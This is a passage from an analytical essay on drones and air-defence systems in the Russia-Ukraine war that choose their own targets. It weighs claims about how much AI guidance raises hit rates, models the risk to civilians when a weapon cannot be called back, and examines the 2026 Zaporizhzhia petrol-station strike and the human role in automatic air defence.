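CSIS claims that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies told Bondar that these figures were correct, but their agreement is not a measurement, and the companies sell the systems. CSIS does not state how many flights either rate is based on.

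A simple model shows what the claim requires. A drone scores a hit if it arrives in the target area, keeps its link to the end and has good aim:

hit rate = share that arrive × share that keep their link × share with good aim

Suppose that 70 per cent of drones arrive, 30 per cent of those keep their link, and 80 per cent of those that keep it are aimed well. The hit rate is then 17 per cent, within the range CSIS gives for drones without guidance. If software makes the link unnecessary, the rate rises to 56 per cent, 3.3 times as high. For this change alone to raise the hit rate three to four times, between 67 and 75 per cent of the drones that arrive must lose their link before impact. That may be true close to a well-protected vehicle, but it is a very high figure for the front as a whole, and CSIS gives no count of lost links to support it.

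Software could also improve the aim, so fewer lost links would be needed to explain the claimed gain. If typical pilots have good aim half the time and the software 80 per cent of the time, a 3.3-fold gain requires only about half of the drones to lose their link. Part of the gain would then have nothing to do with jamming, and terminal guidance would be useful even where there is no jamming.

The claim is also internally inconsistent. A rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent multiplies the hit rate by 3.5 to 8. To reach 75 per cent, about nine drones in ten would have to arrive and five in six of those would have to be aimed well, which leaves little room for losses to breakdowns, bad weather or enemy fire. Highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. The figures also depend on what counts as a hit. Operators told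 Bondar that the software reaches a "reasonable impact radius", which means that it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the weak spot where a strike would destroy it.

Crews may also have saved their few guided drones for easy targets, such as a single vehicle in the open, which would raise the measured hit rate even if the software did nothing. Some Ukrainian units gave up on early guidance kits in 2024, and some pilots preferred to spend the money on another drone. They would hardly have done so if they had seen a fourfold gain.

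Breaking Defense went further and suggested that giving AI guidance to half a fleet would increase its killing power twelvefold. If half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the fleet stayed the same size, it would score only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

The armed forces have good reason to buy a module that costs $100 or less even if the gain is much smaller than three- or fourfold. The spread of terminal guidance is therefore good evidence that it helps, but weak evidence that it helps that much.

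### Other ways to keep a person in control

Armies can also protect the pilot's link instead of replacing the pilot. Each method has drawbacks, but none of them lets a machine choose the target.

| Method | How it works | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | A glass thread that unwinds behind the drone carries video and commands | The reel is heavy and sets the range; the thread can snag or break; each drone needs a pilot |
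| Relay | Another drone repeats the signals from closer to the target or from above the hills | The relay costs money, and the enemy can jam it or shoot it down |
| Satellite link | Signals travel by satellite instead of straight across the front | The terminal is expensive for a small drone, steep dives can break the link, and a company controls the service |
| Changing frequencies | The radio moves to channels that the enemy is not jamming | The radio costs more, and a strong jammer can cover many channels at once |

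Fibre-optic drones are the clearest evidence that jamming does not force militaries to replace the pilot. Russia began to use them in quantity in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Radio noise cannot enter the cable, so the pilot has a sharp picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill, and can still turn away from a civilian at the last moment. But the cable adds weight. A reel with 10 kilometres of it weighs about a kilogram, half the 2-kilogram minimum payload in the ministry's guidance test, and a longer reel leaves less room for explosives. Cable therefore suits targets within 10 or 20 kilometres, but not drones that fly 200.

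A relay helps because jamming is less effective when the transmitter is closer to the drone. In the earlier example, with the operator 8 kilometres from the target, a radio that tolerates noise nine times stronger than the signal loses its link 2 kilometres from the target. A relay as powerful as the operator's transmitter, placed 2 kilometres from the target, reduces that distance to 500 metres. Doing the same without a relay would take a radio that tolerates 25 times as much noise. But the relay is 2 kilometres from the jammer and 6 from the operator, so it already receives noise nine times stronger than the signal and can go no closer. Terminal guidance still has to cover the last 500 metres. CSIS adds that relays are not always available or reliable in fast-changing conditions.

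The evidence on changing frequencies comes largely from manufacturers. Skydio, an American company, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, suffered badly from Russian jamming and damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine. Its successor, the X10D, can resist jamming. Shield AI, another American company, said that its V-BAT aircraft flew successfully against seven powerful jammers at a test range in 2024, using software that works out its position without satellites. The V-BAT later found a Russian air-defence battery 95 kilometres inside contested territory and relayed the position for a rocket strike. These are reconnaissance aircraft that can observe from a distance, whereas an attack drone has to fly right up to any jammer mounted on its target.

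Some pilots fly straight through the jamming. VGI-9, which drone makers told CSIS is among the most widely used targeting systems, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction while the signal is gone. If the drone gets through, the pilot gets the picture back and looks for a target. This works when the jammers form a belt, but not when they also cover the target area.

Ukraine's defence ministry is investing in communication links as well as in guidance. UNN's *Ukraine is testing a new generation of bomber drones* reports that 18 teams tested bombers with secure communication. Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground* reports that drones from eight makers flew up to 25 kilometres and struck targets under various types of jamming, though only some of the makers' drones completed all their tasks. Both reports rest on announcements by the minister,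 but the trials suggest that the ministry believes some links can survive jamming.

### Medium-range drones since spring 2026

Cable is too short to reach far behind the front, and a chain of relays is hard to maintain there, so the pressure to let the machine choose targets should be strongest at that range. According to Axe, Ukraine's fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hit targets up to about 240 kilometres away, began attacking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. He thinks the drones may prove decisive and that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described.

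People still choose the targets of at least some of these drones, because the link holds for most of the flight. The Hornet connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Zhluktenko explained that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellites and cut the connection. Software then guides the drone to the target the operator has marked. These breaks happen without any enemy jamming and last only as long as the dive.

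Some observers think the software does more. One expert told UNN that AI recognises and selects the target in practically all the footage Ukrainian units publish of strikes on distant supply vehicles. Footage can show a frame around a truck, but not whether a person or a program chose that truck. Russian soldiers have published similar videos with coloured frames around vehicles and buildings, and tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* says independent confirmation is not yet possible.

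Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said on 1 July 2026 that a "new technological stage of the war" had made Ukraine's frequent strikes on occupied Crimea possible (Kyiv Independent, *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea*, 2026). He did not say that the drones had chosen their own targets. In June he had told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN that cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them would be "the next step", according to dev.ua. Unless he was hiding a capability, his statements suggest that the Crimea strikes relied on longer range and better guidance, not on drones that select their own targets.

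Fedorov also said that Russia had no answer to the medium-range drones but would eventually find one, and that Ukraine would then need autonomy. By his account, jamming has not yet forced Ukraine to let machines choose targets, even at long range. Ukraine might have to do so if Russia learned to block satellite links over a wide area, or if the company that runs them withdrew the service.

Earlier claims by Fedorov are harder to classify. In May 2025, as minister for digital affairs, he announced a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. The Kyiv Independent reported that the small drones, once released, could locate and hit aircraft, air defences and infrastructure by themselves. Days later Ukraine used drones smuggled in trucks close to Russian air bases to hit, by its own count, 41 aircraft. It said that some drones used AI to follow their planned route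 when they lost their signal, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected their targets.

In that operation, people had chosen the bases and the type of target in advance. An aircraft on a military airfield also stays still and looks distinctive, so software that recognises it makes far fewer choices than software that searches a road for trucks, though "locate and hit" can describe both. Finding a known object at a known place is similar to what American Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s, when they compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

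### Drones that choose their own targets

In the best-known Ukrainian test, described by the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten drones hunted for targets near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. 24tv.ua reports that his team sent piloted drones afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody has published video of the attacks. On a front full of artillery, something else could have caused the damage, and even if the drones caused all of it, most of the ten may have hit nothing. Kokhanovskyy runs a drone company and is working on automatic interception of Russian drones.

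Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), flying without a constant live link was already fairly common, and the new element was letting the machine choose the target. 24tv.ua reports that the experiment was not repeated because the rules require a person to make the final decision. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st drone regiment says his soldiers use systems that lock on and steer the last metres, but none that select targets without an operator. He speaks for one unit, and an officer would be unlikely to admit breaking the rule.

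The evidence of regular use is stronger for Russia, though almost all of it comes from Ukrainian sources. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Serhii Beskrestnov says that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of Molniya drones with autonomous abilities every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. He also describes a drone that flew from Crimea, found a specific target in a Ukrainian port and struck it. In June he had said that both sides were in early combat testing of drones that choose their own targets, so either Russia moved quickly or he is also counting drones that can navigate and recognise objects but don't choose targets. His description of the Molniyas fits the second explanation at least as well, because it stresses navigation by landmarks and flight without constant communication.

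Physical evidence exists for a few cases. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the object-recognition code in the wreckage of the drone from the July strike in Zaporizhzhia. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk, as identifying and selecting targets on its own. It also reports that Russia unveiled the Geran-4, a larger drone with similar abilities, in 2026. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, treats it as established that some Russian weapons keep homing after the link fails, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that others search for and choose targets.

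It remains unclear how common drones that choose their own targets are. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* found, after more than a dozen interviews, that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack, although each ability was available separately. One developer it quotes partly disagreed, saying that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. More recently, Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law told LB.ua that it was still hard to speak of mass use by Russia and that he lacked the full picture. His caution carries some weight because his company would benefit from saying that Russia was using such drones on a large scale.

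Jamming has therefore led both armies to adopt machine guidance on a large scale within about two years. It has not led them to let machines choose targets on a comparable scale, although the parts for this are cheap and often come in the same module as the guidance. ZIR, a Ukrainian module that crews can fit to most strike drones, detects tanks, infantry and civilian cars automatically and can attack without its pilot from up to 3 kilometres away. A unit that buys it for guidance already owns much of what a self-targeting drone needs. Ukraine has held back partly because of its own rule, partly because of the errors that Volkov and others described, and partly because its pilots can usually still find a target before they lose the video feed.

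Russia may have stronger reasons than Ukraine to use drones that find their own targets. It cannot count on an American company's satellites to stay connected to drones deep inside Ukraine, and a drone that finds its own targets there needs no link that Ukraine could jam.

### What would settle the matter

The most important number is the share of drones that lose their link before the pilot has marked a target. Suppose, as in the model above, that an army launches 1,000 drones, 700 arrive and 490 of those lose their link. Good aim again means 80 per cent accuracy.

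| | Links mostly fail late | Links mostly fail early |
|---|---|---|
| Lost after the pilot has marked a target | 400 | 90 |
| Lost before | 90 | 400 |
| Hits under remote control | 168 | 168 |
| Hits with terminal guidance | 488 | 240 |
| Most hits possible if software also chooses targets | 560 | 560 |

If links mostly fail late, letting the machine choose the target adds at most 15 per cent to the hits that terminal guidance already achieves. If they mostly fail early, it could more than double the number of hits. Both figures assume that software finds the right target as reliably as a pilot does, which is doubtful given the complaints about trees and puddles.

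The makers' claim that terminal guidance has solved the jamming problem weakens their argument that jamming makes machine choice indispensable. If terminal guidance really hits 70 to 80 per cent of the time, then links seldom fail before the pilot has marked a target, and even a perfect self-targeting drone could score no more than 25 to 43 per cent more hits from the same number of launches. The only way to reconcile the two is that hit rates leave out flights that never took place. Crews who expect to lose the link early may not launch at all, and a self-targeting drone could fly those missions.

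Ukraine could collect the missing data without letting a machine attack anything by itself. For each flight, a unit would record whether the drone arrived, where and when the link failed, whether the pilot had already marked a target, and what the drone hit. Crews would draw lots to decide which flights use guidance, so they could not save the better drones for easier targets. The military already streams drone video into a shared system where analysts log tanks and strikes. But a jammed drone sends no picture of its last seconds, so a second drone would have to watch from outside the jamming.

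To test its choice of targets, software could run on piloted drones and record what it would have attacked while a person made the actual decisions. Reviewers could then count how often it would have picked a friendly vehicle, a decoy or a civilian. The trials would have to include flights over villages and roads with mixed traffic, because a test in an empty field would miss the most serious mistakes.

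## What is lost when a weapon cannot be called back

Hit rates exclude attacks that a pilot breaks off. Recall means bringing a weapon back after launch, and abort means cancelling its attack before impact. The two differ little for a cheap one-way drone, because the pilot pulls up and either finds another target or crashes the drone in a field.

Operators may stop an attack for several reasons. The pilot may see at 300 metres that what looked like an army truck from 2 kilometres is a bread van. The target may be an army truck, but a woman has just walked out from behind it. Or a commander may have ordered a halt because a ceasefire has begun or friendly troops have reached the village early.

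A pilot usually has to fly closer to see and correct a mistake, and needs live video almost until impact because the scene can change at any moment. Stopping a drone takes only one short command, which a radio can repeat slowly until it gets through noise that would wipe out video. Drones with a receiver might therefore still obey a ceasefire under jamming that has already cut off their pilots' video.

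Attacks that pilots call off leave no wreckage, so it is hard to establish how often this happens. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, and doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. But a pilot can also see civilians and attack anyway, so the control link protects them only if the pilot wants to spare them.

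### No radio, a jammed radio or no time

Some versions of the Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone that costs about $300 to $400, carry no control antenna. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), the appeal is that the enemy has no link to cut and no signal to detect. But the crew cannot call the drone back at any point after launch. People on the ground also lose a warning, because portable detectors find drones by picking up their radio signals. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Serhii Beskrestnov wrote, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

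Jamming prevents a weapon's recall for only part of its flight. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* describes Molniyas with terminal guidance, whose operators can monitor and cancel an attack until the signal fails and may regain control if the drone leaves the jammed area. According to the Russian outlet NSN, the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov goes further, saying that the main task of AI on Russian drones is to find and destroy a target even when the link is jammed. Leonkov is not a government spokesman, and his claim is hard to check because it covers nearly every type of drone at the front.

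No weapon can be called back in its last moments, even with a perfect radio link. Suppose a pilot needs one second to notice a child and one second to decide, and the drone needs one second to turn away. At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone covers 83 metres in those three seconds. If the video arrives two and a half seconds late, which is within the range Ukrainian pilots report, the drone covers about 150 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 900 metres in three seconds.

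### How the risk grows with time

Without recall, the attack depends on what someone saw earlier, and that information gets older as the drone flies. A simple model shows how much this matters. It assumes that:

- the target area held no civilians when a person last looked
- civilians arrive independently of one another, on average one every 120 minutes
- nobody can stop the attack after that last look

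The chance that at least one civilian arrives within *t* minutes is then

chance = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 120)

A 30-second dive gives 0.4 per cent. A 40-minute flight, the longest that a Molniya can make according to UNITED24 Media's *A Russian Drone That Takes Off Every Minute Along Ukraine's Front*, gives 28 per cent. The arrival rate matters as much as the time, as a busier place shows:

| Time since a person last looked | One arrival every 2 hours | One arrival every 5 minutes |
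|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 0.2% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 86% |
| 40 minutes | 28% | Almost 100% |

The 28 per cent includes people who arrive and leave before the drone arrives. If everyone stays exactly ten minutes, only those who arrive in the last ten minutes before the drone are in danger, and the risk levels off at 8 per cent. The model also leaves out how war changes people's movements. Civilians may stay indoors during an alarm, or several rescuers may rush to a place that another drone has just hit.

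The risk depends on how long ago the pilot last looked, not on the length of the flight. A drone that flies for 40 minutes under a pilot's control and steers itself for the last 30 seconds has a risk of 0.4 per cent, because the pilot watches until the final dive. Terminal guidance against a small jammer, which covers 11 seconds in the earlier example, therefore loses very little of what recall provides. A drone without a radio loses all of it, unless someone else can watch the target and impact comes only moments after launch.

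### How the risk grows with the area searched

A weapon that searches for its own target adds another risk, because it may attack something that only resembles the target. If it examines everything in the area,

expected wrong attacks = area searched × look-alikes per square kilometre × share of look-alikes mistaken for targets

For the howitzer order described earlier, that is 6 × 2 × 0.02, or 0.24 wrong attacks. With the same software and countryside, there would be 24 in a box of 30 by 20 kilometres. The second figure assumes enough drones to carry out every attack, since each can strike only once.

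Better recognition lowers the last number in the formula only by reducing mistakes about what an object is. Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE in October that crews can set a Russian drone to follow a railway line until it finds a train and then attack the locomotive, or to look for warehouses by their appearance and the trucks parked nearby. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes a similar example of a drone looking for "the first warehouse" on its way.

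A warehouse full of flour looks much like one full of shells, so software that recognises warehouses perfectly would still mark every civilian one as a target. If a district holds 30 civilian warehouses and one military store, and a drone attacks the first it meets, it has about a 97 per cent chance of hitting a civilian building. A pilot might notice a shop sign or a queue of customers and call off the attack.

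The area a drone searches also grows with its flight time. At 90 kilometres per hour, a drone whose camera covers a strip 200 metres wide searches 3 square kilometres in ten minutes. Another ten minutes doubles the number of look-alikes it passes and makes the commander's information ten minutes older.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, announced that a Russian drone had hit a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Interfax-Ukraine reported his first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

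Beskrestnov had warned of such drones days earlier. On 1 July he reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board had attacked a Ukrainian site, according to UNIAN, and on 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun using these drones in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials say Russia first tested them there in May.

The most detailed account is a New York Times investigation of 24 August, summarised by Meduza (2026). It draws on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that struck the city. They concluded that crews had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that its software then chose the final target, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's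 Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

The investigators' conclusion rests on several findings, none of which is enough by itself.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | No operator could steer them by radio | Drones on a fibre-optic cable do not need a control antenna either |
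| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | No pilot was receiving video by radio | A cable also sends video without radio |
| A small computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone could follow a planned route without satellites | A programmed route does not require software that chooses targets |
| The computer's code listed types of object to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target by type | Whether it did so on this flight |

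The code is the strongest evidence of autonomy, because a drone piloted through a cable would not need it to choose a target. Investigators could read it because the makers had not encrypted the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* rightly describes the missing antennas as only one indication of autonomy.

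What happened in the last seconds of the flight is less certain. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact does not show what it was aiming at. A record of what its camera detected and which object the software selected would settle the question, but the published accounts describe only terrain pictures and code. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, with the Nvidia computers still inside. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

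The accounts also differ on the hardware. The Romanian agency Mediafax, citing Ukrainska Pravda, identified the computer in an earlier Molniya as a FlyCore FC-202 board. Russia may have built more than one version, or a single drone may carry one board to fly it and another to recognise objects. Almost all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, although Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers were its own.

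Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also cites her analysis that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Both can be true, because people can plan a mission and leave the choice of target to software. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is more cautious, reporting only that experts "believe" these were the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop. The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe calls it "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area and the software picked the point to strike.

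Under the Pentagon's definition, whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on how the crew set its target. If they chose this petrol station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the drone would be semi-autonomous. The crew could also use the same software to send the drone to the neighbourhood to attack any propane tank it found, and then it would be autonomous.

Recall might have saved the three people, since a pilot with a live picture could have seen the apartment building and steered around it or pulled away. But piloted drones also crash into buildings. The software may have chosen the tank, but nothing suggests that the crew would have spared the station. Russian forces were already targeting petrol stations, with 13 attacks in Ukraine's Sumy region in June alone, according to a regional official quoted in PBS's *Zelenskyy says Russia is shifting air defenses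 to protect Moscow*. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* describes an explosion at a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting.

Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, as the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed to the New York Times on 31 July. His silence about such drones at the start of July was therefore weak evidence that Ukraine had none. Meduza reports no known deaths from the tests, and McAuliffe writes that the drone is not in mass production.

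### Why test results may not hold elsewhere

Before launching a weapon that nobody can call back, a commander has to rely on tests of what it will do. But the error rate in a test depends on the scenes tested as well as the software. A drone that mistakes one tractor in 50 for a howitzer in April may do worse in July, when harvesters it has never seen are in the fields. Snow, smoke and low sun can also change the rate, as can people on the ground. In Zaporizhzhia, residents now hang plastic tarpaulins at an angle over gas tanks so that cameras will not recognise the shape, 24ur reports. The covers may work, or the software may mark something else as a target instead.

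Navigation can fail in the same way. Beskrestnov says Russian drones without satellite navigation find their way at night partly by the lights of main roads, and has suggested that Ukraine may return to blackouts. A drone tested over lit roads could then lose track of its position and of any boundary its crew had set. He also estimates autonomous drones fly 20 to 40 metres above the ground. That is about the height of many apartment blocks, so test flights over open fields would not reveal the kind of collision that happened in Zaporizhzhia.

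Testing enough scenes takes many flights. If a drone makes no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 trials without a mistake, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. The result applies only to the conditions tested. Running the software on recorded video is much cheaper than flying drones, but it only covers scenes that someone has filmed.

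Drones without radios also cannot send back a record of their mistakes. Beskrestnov has noticed Russian channels offering money for videos of Shahed strikes, and he thinks the drones' makers want the videos so they can analyse how the visual navigation performs. If he is right, the makers know less about their weapons' failures than a unit that receives live video knows about its own.

Identical software can repeat an error across a whole fleet. UNITED24 Media estimates that up to 50,000 Molniyas are launched a month, or a little more than one a minute. At that rate, if each flew for its full 40 minutes, about 46 would be airborne at once. Most Molniyas still have pilots, who could stop after the first mistake. If none had a receiver, a commander who discovered a fault could cancel the next launch but not the 46 or so attacks already under way.

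This makes it harder to apply the ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC urged again in November, according to Anews. The same drone may be predictable over empty steppe and unpredictable in a town, so a rule would have to cover where an army uses a weapon as well as how engineers built it.

### What can replace recall

Armies can build some safeguards into a weapon before launch, but each only partly replaces the ability to recall it, and each has a military disadvantage.

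| Substitute | What it can do | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | End attacks at a fixed hour and keep the commander's information from getting too old | Shorter range and less time to search |
| Boundary | Keep attacks away from places known to hold civilians or friendly troops | Targets that leave the area escape |
| Self-deactivation | Make a drone harmless if it finds nothing | Extra parts, and the enemy may recover the drone intact |
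| Default to no attack | Stop doubtful attacks | More missed targets, and the enemy can create doubt on purpose |

Time limits work well for a ceasefire announced in advance, since crews can stop launching early enough for the last drone to finish its flight. They also limit how much the scene can change after the last look. Under the model above, a commander who accepts a 2 per cent chance that a civilian arrives can let the drone fly for 2.4 minutes after that look, or 3.6 kilometres at 90 kilometres per hour. If a car arrives every five minutes, as at a quiet petrol station, the same 2 per cent risk allows six seconds, or 150 metres. A time limit strict enough for such a place would rule out most flights without a live link.

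Boundaries can limit where the software takes over. Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators fly its AI-equipped long-range drones until they reach a designated grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). The risk of a wrong attack then depends on the size of the grid, not the length of the route.

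If real targets and look-alikes are both spread evenly, halving the grid's area halves both the right and the wrong attacks, so the share of attacks that go wrong stays the same. A smaller grid lowers that share only when the commander knows something about where the enemy is. The limit then hinders her little, because she would want to search there anyway.

Russia relies heavily on limits set before launch. McAuliffe says Russia defines human control as the ability to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it, and that, unlike Ukraine's rules, this definition does not require a human check before each strike. If a Molniya has no receiver, its crew cannot deactivate it after takeoff, so the parameters are the only form of control left under Russia's definition.

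**Self-deactivation** matters when a drone runs out of time or fails to explode. Several Molniyas in the July attack stayed largely intact after they failed to detonate. In another Molniya, Beskrestnov found a separate circuit that sets off an explosion if someone opens the top cover. Russia has a military reason for this, since Ukraine can read the terrain pictures and targeting code on intact drones. A drone that disarms itself and lands gives the enemy the same opportunity, while one that blows itself up in the air can injure people underneath. Encryption would protect the code at little cost, but it would not protect the hardware.

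**A default to no attack** comes closest to what a pilot does when unsure. If engineers made the howitzer software stricter, it might recognise 60 per cent of howitzers instead of 90 and mistake one other vehicle in 500 for a howitzer instead of one in 50. In the earlier box of three howitzers and twelve other vehicles, the drones would then mark 1.8 howitzers on average instead of 2.7, and the share of wrong targets would fall from about one in 12 to one in 76. The army would lose a third of its correct attacks, and the enemy could increase that loss by using covers that make its guns harder to recognise. The rule also doesn't prevent an attack when the software is confident but wrong.

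Engineers could also program a drone to break off if its camera shows people near the target. That would partly address the problem of a changed scene, but most howitzers have a crew beside them. Software that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would have to either spare nearly every howitzer or attack even when people are nearby.

The number of hits lost by breaking off attacks depends above all on when the rule applies. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 launches, where most links fail late, requiring a drone to abandon every attack when its link fails would lose the 320 hits that terminal guidance adds. Requiring it to break off only if no person has marked a target would keep those hits and lose at most the further 72 that software could add by choosing targets itself. Where links mostly fail early, this second rule would lose up to 320 hits, so commanders would be most tempted to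 drop it there.

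## Are people too slow for air defence?

An air-defence crew that holds its fire while a missile approaches may lose its ship, a greater loss than the single target an army misses when its drone breaks off a doubtful attack on a howitzer. The time the crew has to decide depends on how far away its radar first detects the threat and how fast the threat flies.

### How long a crew has

A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly along the curve of the Earth, so a radar can detect a target a little beyond the visible horizon. Over calm water the limit is roughly

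distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

A radar 20 metres up therefore detects a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. Attack drones usually fly higher, and the table uses an assumed detection range of 50 kilometres for them from a radar on land.

| Threat | Speed | Distance at detection | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 900 m/s | 28 km | 31 seconds |
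| Slower sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 28 km | 92 seconds |
| Jet-powered attack drone | 150 m/s | 50 km | 5.6 minutes |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 50 km | 16.7 minutes |

The crew can't use all of this time, because its own missile needs time to reach the target. Suppose the crew's missile flies at 900 metres per second, and the captain wants to hit the threat 10 kilometres out to leave time for a second shot. The crew must then fire within 48 seconds of detecting the slower sea-skimming missile, or within 8 seconds of detecting the faster one. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve a shot, there is time for human approval against the slower missile but not against the faster one.

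Ballistic missiles, which fly in a high arc, also leave little time. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the Iraqi Al Hussein missile takes six to seven minutes from launch to impact, and the shorter-range Al Samoud takes three to four. A battery near the target can track only part of that flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in every step.

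### Slow drones and the shortage of crews

A propeller drone leaves ample time for one decision, but there may be hundreds of them. The number of crews a defender needs is

crews = drones per hour × minutes per interception ÷ 60 ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In the last full week of November 2026, Russia launched about 273 drones a day at Ukraine, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Suppose that half a day's drones, 137, cross one region within an hour, and that a crew needs 15 minutes to launch an interceptor drone, chase its target and get ready for the next. President Zelensky puts the average success rate of interceptor drones at 68 per cent, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. The region then needs

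137 × 15 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 50 crews

If all 273 drones came evenly over ten hours, ten crews would be enough. But the attacker chooses when and where to strike. With ten regions to protect, the defender needs 500 crews, and 450 of them may be idle that night.

By the same calculation, automating the flying would save far more crews than automating the approval of attacks. If software flew the interceptor and cut the crew's work from 15 minutes to 5, the region would need 17 crews instead of 50. If crews still flew by hand but no longer spent ten seconds approving each attack, the saving would be about half a crew. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that mass attacks defeat manual defence because an operator can engage only so many targets a minute. That is true, but operators spend most of that time flying. At ten seconds each, one person could approve all 137 attacks in 23 minutes,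 if they could stay attentive.

### From manual to automatic fire

Most air-defence systems let the crew choose how much the machine does. The modes differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Mode | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Chooses the target and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies objects and suggests targets | Authorises each shot | No shot |
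| Automatic | Also ranks the targets and fires | Watches, and can stop a shot | The system fires |

A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight. But Hawley describes the automatic mode as close to all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the system without switching the mode off.

Navies wanted faster defences after 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles. The Phalanx and similar Soviet and French weapons entered service between 1978 and 1980. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, 89 states now operate air-defence systems, and many of the short-range ones can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for stricter certification of military AI, treats the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot as established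 weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly not opposed these systems. Stop Killer Robots, cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*, gave two reasons: the weapons fire at munitions rather than people, within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings, and operators can override them. The first reason is much stronger, because an override is close to useless to an operator who has six seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the gun.

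Governments sometimes describe this veto as approval. Lord Astor, answering for the British defence ministry in 2014, said that a human authorises every weapons release, even by the Phalanx. For a Phalanx in automatic mode, his statement is true only if switching it on counts as authorising whatever it later shoots at.

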